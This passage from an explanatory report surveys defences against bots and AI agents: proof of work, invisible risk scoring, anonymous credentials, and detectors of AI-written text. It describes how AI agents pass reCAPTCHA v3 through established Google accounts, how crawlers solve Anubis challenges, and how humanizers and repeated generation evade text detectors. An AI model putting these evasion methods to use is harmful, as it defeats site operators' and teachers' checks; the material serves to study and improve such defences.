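An average sender would stay within either limit, but many people send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton looked at a day of email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. A limit of eight times the average would have stopped 0.62% of them from sending all their legitimate email, and a limit of four times the average would have stopped 1.56%. Measured by the hour, the two limits would have restricted 5% and 13% of customers. These figures are higher because hijacked machines can calculate all night, while many people switch on their computer, send their email and switch it off again.

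The numbers are rough, and some, such as the million hijacked machines, are guesses. But Laurie and Clayton thought a workable scheme would need a margin of many orders of magnitude between honest and criminal use, and they found a factor of four or eight. No plausible correction to the estimates would close that gap. In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, a mailing-list discussion from 2018, Clayton stressed the paper's point that proof of work does not show who is honest and who is a spammer, and not just that hijacking offers a way round the scheme.

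### The replies

Nobody who answered Laurie and Clayton defended requiring the same proof of work for every email. Adam Back wrote in 2004 that he was using Hashcash to reduce the number of good messages that spam filters threw away, not demanding it from everyone. He also pointed to a system that required proof of work only for the first message to a new contact. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that such additions might change the calculations but brought many complications, and that the figures showed proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself". Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring it only for messages that a filter already suspected.

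Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) offered the most developed reply. In its scheme, every new sender's computer must do a lot of work for each email. The amount drops after a few messages without spam and rises again for a while as soon as a filter catches the sender spamming. Liu simulated this with a filter that recognised 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. Spammers needed an average of 349 seconds of computing time per message, slightly more than the 346 that Laurie and Clayton had called for, while honest senders needed 52. At 52 seconds per message, a computer can still send about 1,660 emails a day.

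In Liu's scheme a filter determines which senders must do the proof of work, and a recipient with a filter that good could simply delete the spam. The work requirement helps mainly when the filter is wrong, because a sender under false suspicion loses some computing time instead of the message. This benefit is much smaller than the one Dwork and Naor had in mind. Liu's model also assumes that everybody takes part, but Hashcash never came into wide use for email. In 2009 Shostack + Friends' *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* noted that a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton had yet to appear.

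### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Proof of work returned in 2025 as a defence against AI crawlers, programs that download websites in bulk for AI companies. Operators of small sites complained that crawlers ignored requests to stay away and overloaded their servers. Many installed Anubis, a free program that stands between a website and its visitors. Scrappey, a web-scraping company, lists the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive, the video software project FFmpeg and UNESCO's digital repositories among Anubis's users.

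Anubis sends the visitor's browser a string of characters. The browser has to find a number that, when appended to the string, gives a hash that starts with four zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. The browser then gets a cookie that lets it in for a week.

*Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, the post that introduced the program, puts little emphasis on how much computation the challenge takes. It explains that the most common AI scrapers can't run JavaScript, which the challenge is written in, and that most of the others lack the modern features it uses. Anubis lets in any scraper that solves the challenge, on the grounds that it is now "functionally a browser". So Anubis at first worked much like a new CAPTCHA, by requiring something that existing bots couldn't yet do.

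Passing an Anubis challenge takes little computation. Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, found that the smallest free machine on Google's cloud could compute about two million hashes a second. If each of the 11,508 people who had starred Anubis on the code-sharing site GitHub ran a protected website, he estimated, that machine could earn a week's access to all those sites in about six minutes. Ormandy's short program solved a real challenge in 0.017 seconds. He added that people with old or limited devices were filling the Anubis forums with complaints, so the burden falls mostly on visitors with little computing power.

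By August 2025 some crawlers had adapted. Codeberg, a Berlin non-profit that hosts software projects, reported that many AI scrapers "had learned how to solve the Anubis challenges" (quoted by Scrappey). Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* adds that the traffic slowed the site severely and that some of it came from networks run by Huawei. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN gave this as a reason not to adopt such a system, because the crawlers' owners would add code to solve the challenges once they got in the way. But Codeberg also said that Anubis had kept out most scraping for several months, which is a worthwhile benefit from a free program that takes little effort to install.

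Codeberg and others could require more zeros, but each additional zero multiplies the work by 16 for every visitor. Ormandy's free machine solves a challenge with four zeros in 0.03 seconds, but would need 8 seconds for six zeros and over two minutes for seven. If such a machine costs one cent an hour, it would have to run for about 12 minutes per challenge to cost a crawler as much as one solution from a service that charges $2 per thousand.

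## Invisible scoring and credentials: trusting the browser, account or person

A site can judge visitors by their browser, account, network and behaviour instead of setting a puzzle or a calculation. This approach, known as risk scoring, is now the most common defence. *Broken Gates*, by Behzad Ousat and colleagues, found at least one of four leading bot-defence products on the front pages of 35,786 popular websites. Of these sites, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, which never shows a puzzle, and 25% used reCAPTCHA v2.

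### Deciding without a puzzle

When a visitor presses "log in" on a page with reCAPTCHA v3, a script fetches a token from Google. The site's server sends the token back to Google with a secret key and receives a score. Google's developer guide, *reCAPTCHA v3*, defines 1.0 as very likely a good interaction and 0.0 as very likely a bot. Each site chooses how to act on the score. Most let in anyone who scores 0.5 or above, and they can ask the rest for further proof, such as a code sent to a phone.

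Google keeps its scoring method secret. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) lists the signals that typically feed such a score, including cursor paths, scrolling and typing rhythm, the type of device, the reputation of the internet address and any Google cookies in the browser. Rijo also reports that on the free version, once a site passes a million assessments in a month, every visitor gets a fixed score of 0.9, with no visible sign that scoring has stopped. An attacker with enough traffic could presumably push a site over that limit.

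Turnstile is made by Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web. It also runs its checks in the background, though some visitors see a box to tick. The checks mainly test whether the browser is an ordinary one, and the site gets a pass or a fail instead of a score. Cloudflare reported that after the switch to Turnstile, the average time a visitor spent on a check fell from 32 seconds to about one. That removes the main drawback of harder puzzles, which waste honest visitors' time more than they raise attackers' costs.

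### What a solving service can't supply

reCAPTCHA v3 also resists the solving services. All seven services in *Broken Gates* passed every reCAPTCHA v2 test, and the six that sell Turnstile passes succeeded every time too. On v3, three of the seven never reached a score above 0.5. The others managed it 26%, 30%, 41% and 63% of the time, for an average of 23% across all seven.

A CAPTCHA-solving service solves the test in its own browser and gives the customer the resulting token. This is enough for reCAPTCHA v2, because the token records that someone solved the puzzle. A v3 token carries a score for the browser that requested it, and the service's browser has little history to support a high score. Turnstile has no puzzle either, yet the services pass it every time, so removing the puzzle does not by itself prevent outsourcing.

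An AI agent can avoid the problem by working inside a browser that already has a history. Of the agents that Ousat and colleagues tried as supplied, only NanoBrowser consistently passed v3. It runs as an extension in a person's own copy of Chrome, which is signed in to their account. To find out why it passed, the researchers ran four other set-ups of agent software in four kinds of browser, making 20 attempts with each combination. The table counts the agents that passed at least 18 times; the others never passed.

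| Browser | reCAPTCHA v3 | reCAPTCHA v2, invisible version | Turnstile, invisible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own bundled browser | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Chrome, private window | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Chrome with a new Google account | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Chrome with an established Google account | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Successful logins with the established account scored between 0.7 and 1.0 on v3, while any other browser scored 0.1. The established account had a record of ordinary use, and its browser held the cookies and browsing history from that use. The researchers changed the account and the history together, so their experiment can't separate their effects.

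Human-like movement had little effect on whether v3 accepted a visitor. One agent, OpenManus, fills in each field in a single step and can click without moving the pointer, and v3 still let it in, though Turnstile blocked it in every browser. Earlier attackers had trained programs to imitate human mouse movements on v3, which an attacker with a trusted browser doesn't need to do. *Broken Gates* cites one such program that succeeded 99.6% of the time after months of training.

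The choice of AI model affected only whether the agent completed the form. Across four models and two kinds of agent software, agents finished 710 of 800 logins, and every finished login scored 0.9 or higher. A site can't solve this by requiring a higher score, because genuine users score in the same range.

### Other tests of the same defences

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five invisible detectors, including reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile and Proof of Human, and found significant differences in how well they detect AI agents. Roundtable sells Proof of Human, so it benefits if the other detectors appear worse.

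Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven AI browsing agents tested in the academic paper *FP-Agent* (2026). The paper's own detector, which uses how agents behave on a page, caught all seven, though an attacker could respond by changing how an agent types and clicks.

The v3 scores in *Broken Gates* come from a few test pages, and Google's scoring can change over time and vary between sites. An agent with an established account might therefore score higher or lower elsewhere.

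### A cost that attackers pay once

These findings complicate the idea that a CAPTCHA works by making each attempt expensive. hCaptcha (2026), which sells both puzzles and invisible checks, still says that two of the main benefits of its puzzles are raising attackers' costs and slowing them down. Ousat and colleagues found that once an agent had a trusted browser, v3 added no measurable cost to an attempt. The attacker still had to pay for the AI model and wait one to three minutes for each login, but the same would have been true on an unprotected site.

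The attacker does have to get the account. If an established account costs *A* and is good for *M* passes before Google stops trusting it, and if running the agent costs *a* per successful login, then

cost per pass = *a* + *A*/*M*

A $5 account would add half a cent to the cost of each pass if it lasted for 1,000 passes. If Google stopped trusting it after ten, it would add 50 cents, far more than any solving service charges. *Broken Gates* gives neither *A* nor *M*, because the researchers already had a suitable account. Google showed no sign of trusting that account less after hundreds of logins, but these were to a few test pages with the right password. A thief trying stolen passwords would produce thousands of failed logins on other people's sites, which Google could notice.

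So the defence can still make attacks harder, but only if trusted accounts are scarce and lose trust when someone overuses them. A new Gmail account, which is cheap to get, failed the test. An old one takes time to create, but millions of people have one and some would sell theirs. Ousat and colleagues therefore recommend tying trust to something an attacker can't easily transfer, such as a particular device.

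### Tokens that hide their owner

A credential gives a website an explicit guarantee about a visitor instead of a score based on guesswork. A device maker or other issuer checks something about the visitor and gives their device a cryptographic token to show to websites. But if every site reported those tokens back to the issuer, the issuer could track people across the web. Cryptography Engineering (2026) warns that routine identity checks, done badly, could create a "citizen-level transcript" of everything a person does online.

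Privacy Pass is a way of issuing tokens that avoids this. Its developers created it in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, from Cloudflare's frequent CAPTCHAs. One version relies on blind signatures, which work a little like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, gives back the original number. In simplified form:

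1. The visitor's device picks a random token, turns it into a number *h*, and picks another random number *r*.
2. It sends the issuer *h* × *r*ᵉ, which hides *h*.
3. The issuer checks the visitor, for example with a CAPTCHA, and raises the number to the power *d*. The result equals *h*ᵈ × *r*.
4. The device divides by *r*, which leaves *h*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on the token.
5. The device later shows a website the token and signature. The site raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that it gets *h*.

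With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a device with *h* = 5 and *r* = 2 sends the issuer 7 and gets back 28. The device divides 28 by 2 and shows the website 5 and 14, and 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and for every other request it signed, some value of *r* would also lead to 5 and 14. Even if the issuer and the website share their records, the numbers don't reveal which request came from which visitor.

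The token proves only that someone once passed the issuer's check. Websites accept each token once, but nothing ties it to the person who earned it. If one solved CAPTCHA earned 100 tokens, a service that charges $2 per thousand solutions could supply tokens for 0.002 cents each. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges that if a visitor with 100 tokens starts misbehaving after using the first few, the issuer can't cancel the rest.

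### Vouching for the device

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, use the same system with a stricter check. Apple confirms that the request comes from a genuine device running approved software, and a separate issuer signs the token. Each device gets a limited, regularly renewed batch of tokens, so a website can limit how often one device visits without learning whose it is. This privacy depends on Apple and the issuer not combining their records.

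The token proves that a genuine device made the request, though a program may be operating it. An attacker can buy many phones. Suppose a second-hand phone costs $100 and yields 100 tokens a day. Over two years it would supply 73,000 tokens at about 0.14 cents each, which is within the range that solving services charge. At five tokens a day, each would cost 2.7 cents. The limit on tokens per device therefore matters more than the difficulty of faking a device.

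Google proposed a version for web browsers, called Web Environment Integrity, and abandoned it in 2023. It would have shown each site which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that sites could then have admitted only approved browsers, which would have made it almost impossible to launch a new one.

In April 2026 Google again relied on the device, announcing a new challenge in which suspicious visitors scan a QR code with a phone (Zhen, 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*). The challenge is meant to make automated fraud "economically unviable", though Zhen gives no figures for what passing would cost. A preview became available on 24 July, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*.

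On Android, a visitor scans the code, presses a button to confirm and returns to the website. The phone must have Google Play services, the background software that comes with most Android phones. The check shows that somebody with a compatible phone responded, and Google vouches for the result. But a bot could send a picture of the code to a paid worker, as bots have long done with puzzles. Google could limit how many codes each phone may scan, and the worker's employer would then need more phones.

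### Scarcity without special hardware

Mozilla thinks sites don't need to know what device a visitor has. Bots do most of their harm by acting at a scale no person could match, so limiting how much each visitor can do would be enough if attackers couldn't easily pose as more visitors. To make that harder, a site could tie each visitor to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing.

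This is the idea behind Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. For example, a VPN provider could endorse each paying subscriber's browser. A website would exchange the endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance, then raise the balance for good behavior and lower it for bad. The site would learn only that the visitor was within the limit, not the balance or who had endorsed the visitor.

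A hidden balance also makes credentials harder to share. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) describes one design for such tokens, in which the visitor hands over the credential with each request and gets an updated one back. A seller can't rent the same credential to a hundred bots at once, though they can still give it to one bot at a time. A site can also cancel the credential by not returning an updated one.

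rud.is (2026) objects that people will farm endorsements, and that the obvious remedy, checking the hardware, leads back to the scheme Google abandoned. Mozilla's own account contains a reason to expect farming. Because a website can't see who endorsed a visitor, it has to give every new credential the same starting balance, set low enough for the weakest endorser it accepts. Attackers will look for that endorser. If its endorsements cost them 10 cents and the starting balance allows 50 requests, each request costs 0.2 cents, however hard the other endorsements are to get. Sites can start with a very low balance and let visitors earn more, but then honest newcomers have to wait as well.

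*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that PACT was still in development at the end of July 2026. So nobody has measured how well it resists real attackers.

### Agents that identify themselves

Some AI agents have no reason to pass as people. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key and signs every request with the matching private key. A website can then check that the request came from that operator. According to Cloudflare, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms.

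The agent's operator vouches for itself with a signature, which proves where a request came from but not what the customer intends. An attacker can't forge the signature but can open an account with the operator and send requests through it. Because the website can limit or block the operator's traffic, a well-run operator has a reason to police its users, and it can do so by closing their accounts.

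A malicious agent does not have to sign. Since July 2026, Google's customers have had a dashboard that separates verified agents from suspected ones, but the difficult cases will be in the suspected group or missing from it altogether. Traffic statistics can miss bots too. Automated requests made up 57.4% of requests for web pages across Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026, according to figures that Rijo cites. Fortune (2026) reported that detection systems count only bots that declare themselves or match a known signature, so the true share may be higher.

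Signatures suit companies that send millions of requests and don't mind being recognised, but they suit an individual's assistant less well because a signature unique to one person would let sites track that person. Under PACT, an agent could carry its user's anonymous credential instead. The site would give the agent no more access than it gives the user, and the user would lose standing if the agent misbehaved.

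### One credential per person

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed credentials that show holders are real people without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms, even if they work together.

One way to do this starts with a secret number *x* that the person's phone creates. After checking that the person hasn't registered before, the issuer adds a scrambled version of *x* to a public list. To join a site called *S*, the phone calculates

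pseudonym = *H*(*x*, *S*)

where *H* is a hash function like the one in proof of work. It also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that *x* is behind some entry on the list without revealing which. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at *S*, so the site can spot a second account or enforce a ban. At another site the pseudonym looks unrelated.

World ID is a working example. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, photographs people's irises with a spherical camera called the Orb. The system calculates a code from the irises, compares it with the codes of everyone who registered earlier, and rejects repeats. A website learns that the visitor holds a credential belonging to one pair of eyes, and it has to trust World that this is true.

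Such a limit is attractive because better AI doesn't loosen it. A more capable model can read any puzzle and imitate any mouse movement, but it can't present another person's irises to an Orb. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts on a site needs credentials from 10,000 people. This advantage depends on the issuer meeting people in person. If the issuer checks them by video, the limit again depends on whether AI can fake a face.

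People can still sell their credentials. CoinDesk reported in May 2023, before World ID's public launch, that traders in China were offering verified accounts for $30 or less. An issuer can make this harder by periodically asking for a new face or iris scan, but a seller who stays in touch with the buyer can supply one. People can also let an AI agent use their credential, so a credential doesn't show that a person is at the keyboard.

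Even so, the $30 price of a credential would buy 15,000 CAPTCHA solutions at $2 per thousand. Paying $30 would make a spam account that earns half a cent unprofitable. It would not stop a ticket scalper who makes $20 a ticket and can buy two tickets per person, because the first concert would cover the price and the scalper could reuse the credential for the next one. The two-ticket limit does stop the scalper from buying a thousand tickets with one credential.

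### The people without a credential

Any credential shuts out people who can't get it. Heise's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* says Google's phone check could be a problem for people whose Android phones run without Google's software. CyberInsider lists the privacy-focused systems GrapheneOS, CalyxOS and /e/OS among those affected. World ID requires a trip to an Orb, and many people don't have one nearby.

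Google says in its help page for the phone check that the feature is experimental and that anyone who can't complete it can choose a picture or sound puzzle instead. PACT's designers likewise expect sites to offer CAPTCHAs or ordinary logins to visitors without an endorsement. But bots can choose these alternatives too, so the new test adds little security while the old one remains available, because an attacker will take whichever is cheaper. A site can remove the old test only by turning away honest people who can't pass the new one.

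A site could, for instance, let visitors with a credential buy tickets at once and limit those who take the puzzle instead to one purchase after a delay. This would reduce the harm from bots that take the puzzle, but it would also give worse service to people without the right phone.

### Who watches and who decides

Anonymous credentials protect privacy less in practice than in theory, because a website can still recognise a visitor from an internet address, cookies or the timing of visits. Iris scans raise a separate worry, because people can't change their irises if the scans leak. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting data there.

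Cloudflare admits that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A system built to show that a visitor has stayed within a limit could later show a visitor's age or nationality, and websites or governments might start to demand it. Cloudflare answers that sites already demand logins and block people who use privacy tools, and that these methods reveal more than an anonymous token would. Cloudflare would help run the new system, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The comparison also works only if sites drop the older methods, and they may prefer to keep both.

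A dishonest issuer could also sell credentials for people who don't exist, or refuse a credential to somebody it dislikes. Cloudflare proposes testing any new scheme by whether anyone in the world can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. Private Access Tokens fail that test if sites start to require them.

More issuers would reduce dependence on any one of them, but would also weaken the limit on how many credentials one person can hold. With five independent issuers, one person can hold five credentials, and attackers will buy from whichever issuer checks least carefully. If the issuers compared records to prevent this, they would create the central register of people that anonymous credentials are meant to avoid. Mozilla suggests that browsers send encrypted reports that would show a site how much abuse came through each issuer, but not which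 issuer vouched for any particular visitor. The site could then stop accepting credentials from the worst issuers, though only after some abuse had occurred.

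## Detecting AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text, like a CAPTCHA, is meant to pass humans and fail machines. Teachers run detectors on essays, editors on submissions and websites on product reviews. For a detector, the perceptual gap is the share of human-written texts it passes minus the share of AI-written texts it passes.

A CAPTCHA designer can choose a question that machines answer badly, but an AI-text detector has only a finished text to analyze. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes this as Turing's game played backwards, because Turing's interrogator could follow up an odd answer with another question. A teacher can still ask a student to defend an essay's argument or apply it to a new case. This doesn't prove who wrote the essay, but it tests whether the student understands it, which is often what the teacher wants to know.

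The defender also has the advantage in training data. In the image-grid experiments, the attacker retrained its solver on the defender's pictures. A detector's maker can generate a million essays with any public language model, all certain to be AI-written, and can collect as much human writing from before ChatGPT as it likes. Emi and Spero (2024), of the detector company Pangram Labs, run their detector on a large store of human writing and pick out the passages it wrongly flags. They generate a counterpart to each passage with a language model, then train the detector on both.

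The attacker has an advantage because language models learn by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write exactly as people do. A program that solves image CAPTCHAs only has to identify objects such as buses, but a language model's basic training reduces the differences between its writing and people's that a detector needs.

### Surprise as a clue

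Several early detectors relied on perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns high probability to the words in a text. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but people can also write predictably, especially in a second language. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors called 61.3% of the essays AI-written, and 89 of the 91 essays set off at least one detector. The researchers then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, and the average fell to 11.6%.

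Newer detectors learn from labelled examples and can use many other clues. Schnell compares Liang's result with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from one graduate admissions test. These detectors distinguished human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Their task was easier because they only had to handle one kind of essay and one source of AI text.

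### A ceiling on every detector

Every possible essay has some probability of being written by a person and some probability of being written by a given AI model. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two probabilities across all essays. It is 0 if people and the model are equally likely to write each essay, and 1 if no essay could come from both.

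A detector scores each text and flags those above some threshold. For any set of texts, the chance that the AI produces one of them exceeds the chance that a person does by at most TV. The flagged texts are one such set, so

share of AI text caught ≤ false-positive rate + TV

where the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags. With TV at 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. To catch 90% at the same false-positive rate, it needs a TV of at least 0.89.

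Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC is also the average share of AI text caught as the false-positive rate runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the ceiling above, and remembering that no detector can catch more than 100%, gives

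AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

This holds for any two sources of text and any detector. The pessimistic forecast that people often draw from it also assumes that better language models have a smaller TV from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this is very hard to check and offer two small experiments. In one, simple networks of different sizes learned artificial sequences of three symbols. In the other, the researchers compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups because they could not otherwise have estimated the probabilities. TV fell as model size increased in both experiments. That is thin evidence about modern chatbots,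 whose further training to be helpful and well organised may make their prose less like ordinary human writing.

### More text from the same source

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a defender often has more than one text to go on. A social network that suspects an account of being a bot can read all its posts. If *n* posts come independently from the same source, the TV for the whole batch is roughly

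1 − e^(−*nC*)

for large *n*, where *C* is a number that is above zero whenever the two sources differ at all. The distance therefore grows towards 1, and the ceiling on AUROC rises with it.

Suppose the best possible detector flags about 60% of AI-written posts and 40% of human-written ones, which means the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of post is about 0.2. The detector is right about 60% of the time on a single post, but if it judges 101 independent posts from one account and goes with the majority, it is right about 98% of the time. The number of posts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the TV means about four times as many posts are needed. The same arithmetic applies to repeated CAPTCHA puzzles, but those require extra work from the user, while the posts already exist.

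Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two passages from the same source instead of one.

One essay provides much less information than 101 independent posts because its sentences share a topic and a line of thought. The paper extends its result to such dependent samples, and more text is needed as the dependence increases. The result also assumes that all the text comes from one source. That assumption is false if a person writes half of an account's posts and a chatbot writes the rest, or if a student rewrites every other paragraph of an AI draft.

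The two theorems are compatible because TV can be small for a sentence and large for an essay, and the ceiling applies to however much text the detector sees. But neither theorem gives a figure for real essays, and Schnell argues that no single figure exists. Human writing does not follow one distribution, since a child in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language all write differently. An AI model's output also changes with its version, its instructions and any later editing.

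Test results can still put a lower limit on TV because, by the first inequality, TV is at least the share of AI text caught minus the false-positive rate. If a detector does well in a test, the human and AI texts in that test must have been far apart.

### Commercial detectors since 2025

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, gave four detectors 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from news and novels to restaurant reviews and résumés. They also had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a counterpart to every passage. The results below use a score of 0.5 as the threshold for every detector.

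| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| Free detector trained on GPT-2 text | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector catches nearly all the AI text only because it flags nearly everything. Many of the stories about useless detectors may come from tools like this one. Short passages are also harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human-written text in one genre, and GPTZero missed over 10% of the AI text in about half the combinations of genre and model.

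Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial products on text from newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published authors, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. When the models wrote from a short instruction such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", Pangram caught all 297 passages, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. The TV between the two sets of writing must therefore have been close to 1, far above the 0.2 in the worked examples. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and on new texts from three recent models.

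Epoch AI then showed each model five passages by one of the writers and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitations in scientific writing, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitations of scientists, though there were only 33 of them. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which probably leave less room for a personal style that a model would fail to copy.

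Free detectors that rely on perplexity have done much worse on recent AI text. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had AI models reword news items, speeches and press releases from US federal agencies in a stereotyped AI style without changing the facts. On rewrites by models from 2026, two well-known free detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. Scores below 0.5 mean that they more often rated the human text as the likelier to be AI-written. A general-purpose AI model called Jev did far better when asked who had produced each text, with an AUROC of 0.94 over all the rewrites, including some by older models. But at its natural threshold of 50%, it also called 24% of the human originals AI-written, which would rule it out for judging students.

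### Paraphrasers and humanizers

Someone who wants to hide AI writing can have another program reword it. Sadasivan and colleagues did this up to five times in a row, which took about 36 seconds for a passage of roughly 200 words. The AUROC of one perplexity-style detector fell from 0.965 to 0.252. A trained detector that had caught every AI passage at a 1% false-positive rate caught 60% after rewording. Human raters thought that about 70% of the reworded passages preserved the content well.

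Companies now sell tools called "humanizers" that do this. Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. In a 2026 study, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, defeated both detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues collected 642 abstracts of academic papers, nearly half of them from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots. They had Gemini 3 Flash either reword each abstract or write a new one from the paper, and then ran the results through Undetectable AI. The table combines their figures for the 2013–15 papers with Epoch AI's.

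| Text | Passed Pangram | Passed GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages (Epoch AI) | 100% | 100% |
| AI, short instruction | 0% | 0.7% |
| AI, imitating an author's style | 10% | 11% |
| Human abstracts, 2013–15 (Karr and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |
| AI, new abstract written from the paper | 2.6% | 16% |
| AI, rewording of the human abstract | 36% | 62% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 98.5% | 96% |

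The perceptual gap for the same detector ranges from less than two points to 100, depending on what the writer does with the AI text.

The ranking of humanizers can change quickly. Wang and colleagues report results from a public leaderboard that tested 11 humanizers against seven commercial detectors in October 2026. On average, the detectors gave text from the best tool, WriteHuman, a 96% probability of being human. Undetectable AI, which had thoroughly beaten Pangram and GPTZero in the abstracts, came last with 13%. Detector makers may have trained on its output in the meantime, or the different texts and settings may explain the drop.

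Humanizers also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found that each of 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, but the range for numbers and names alone was still 11% to 58%. The tools that evaded detection best did not reliably do more damage, so a careful user can probably find one that evades detection well and does relatively little damage. The user still has to check the result against the original, which a student might take the time to do but someone posting fake reviews will not.

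A writer may not need a humanizer at all if the detector is on open sale. Gemini 3.1 Pro's style imitations passed Pangram 20% of the time, so someone who kept generating new versions and checking them would need five attempts on average, if each had the same chance. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's fee at about 2 cents a passage. If generating a passage costs another cent, a pass costs

*a*/*p* = $0.03 / 0.2 = $0.15

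Companies that sell AI-text detectors let writers check, for a small fee, whether their text passes, which is the same feedback a CAPTCHA gives a solver. A school could withhold this feedback by using a detector that students can't access.

### People who know the style

People can learn to recognise AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI models. Four readers who seldom used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did little better than guessing. They caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, though they felt quite sure of their answers. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

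Readers who often used language models had learned to look for words that models often use, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human reporters keep writing "says" where a model varies the verb. The other readers took any rare word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

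Neither paraphrasing nor instructions to sound human fooled the five readers as a group. They caught all 30 articles that OpenAI's o1-pro wrote under such instructions. GPTZero caught 47% of those, Binoculars 7%, and Pangram 90% or 97% depending on the version. Individual readers were less reliable. One who had caught nearly all the earlier AI articles caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to sound human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

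Five readers are a small sample, and the researchers recruited four of them because they resembled the first, whose score was almost perfect. The result shows that some people can detect AI-written text, but not how many can. The newest model in the study dates from 2024, and readers would have to keep learning how later models write. At $2 per reader, a vote of five costs $10 an article, several hundred times as much as an automatic check.

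Unlike with warped letters, people improve with practice here: the more AI text they read, the better some of them become at recognising it.

### Watermarks

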